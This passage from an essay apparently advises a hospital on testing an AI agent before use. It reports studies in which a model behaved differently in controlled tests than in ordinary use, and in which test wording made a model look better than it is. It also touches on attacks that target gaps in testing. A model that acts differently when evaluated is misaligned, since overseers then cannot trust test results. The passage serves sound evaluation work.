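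A single setting can improve one safety property and damage another. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason before acting made attacks on it far less likely to succeed. When Zahraei and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, the share of disagreeable documents it reported faithfully fell from 66.7% to 10.3%. The models and the kinds of reasoning differ, so the two effects may not occur together. Still, a hospital would be unwise to test one property with reasoning on and another with it off. Stanford HAI notes that no shared framework exists for measuring such trade-offs. Until one does, the hospital has to run every test on the exact configuration it plans to use.

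### Whether test results carry over to real use

A critic can object that no list of tests is enough because models behave differently in tests and in use, and there is good evidence that they do. Walters and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in a controlled test and with its ordinary web search. It answered without opening a page in 9.9% of searches in the test and 53.6% in ordinary use, and its rate of contradicted citations rose from 1.0% to 2.6%. The wording of a test can also make a model look better than it is. Requiring Luna to finish with a fixed answer line lowered its rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

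The same study also found that, for seven of nine types of failure, prompts that Luna failed in ordinary use were more likely to cause failures in the controlled test, with odds 1.8 to 6.5 times as high. Test results may therefore be a better guide to where a model will fail than to how often it will fail.

The objection applies most strongly to passing results. A model that gives way to 30% of mistaken challenges in a test has a problem, whatever its exact rate on the wards, so the list is still useful for ruling models out. To show that a model is suitable, the hospital can bring the test closer to real use by running the agent on actual questions without showing staff the answers. After 110 days it would have 30,000 results from its own patients, guidelines and search engine, and would not need to rely on benchmark results carrying over.

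Silent running doesn't test how the agent behaves under pressure from staff, or whether they come to trust it too much, because they can't see its answers. The hospital could measure both in a small supervised release, with a pharmacist checking each answer before anyone acts on it. Attacks are harder to test for, because attackers may not appear until the agent is worth attacking, and then they will look for whatever the tests missed. The hospital therefore needs limits that hold even when the model fails, such as a closed set of documents and a narrow range of questions.
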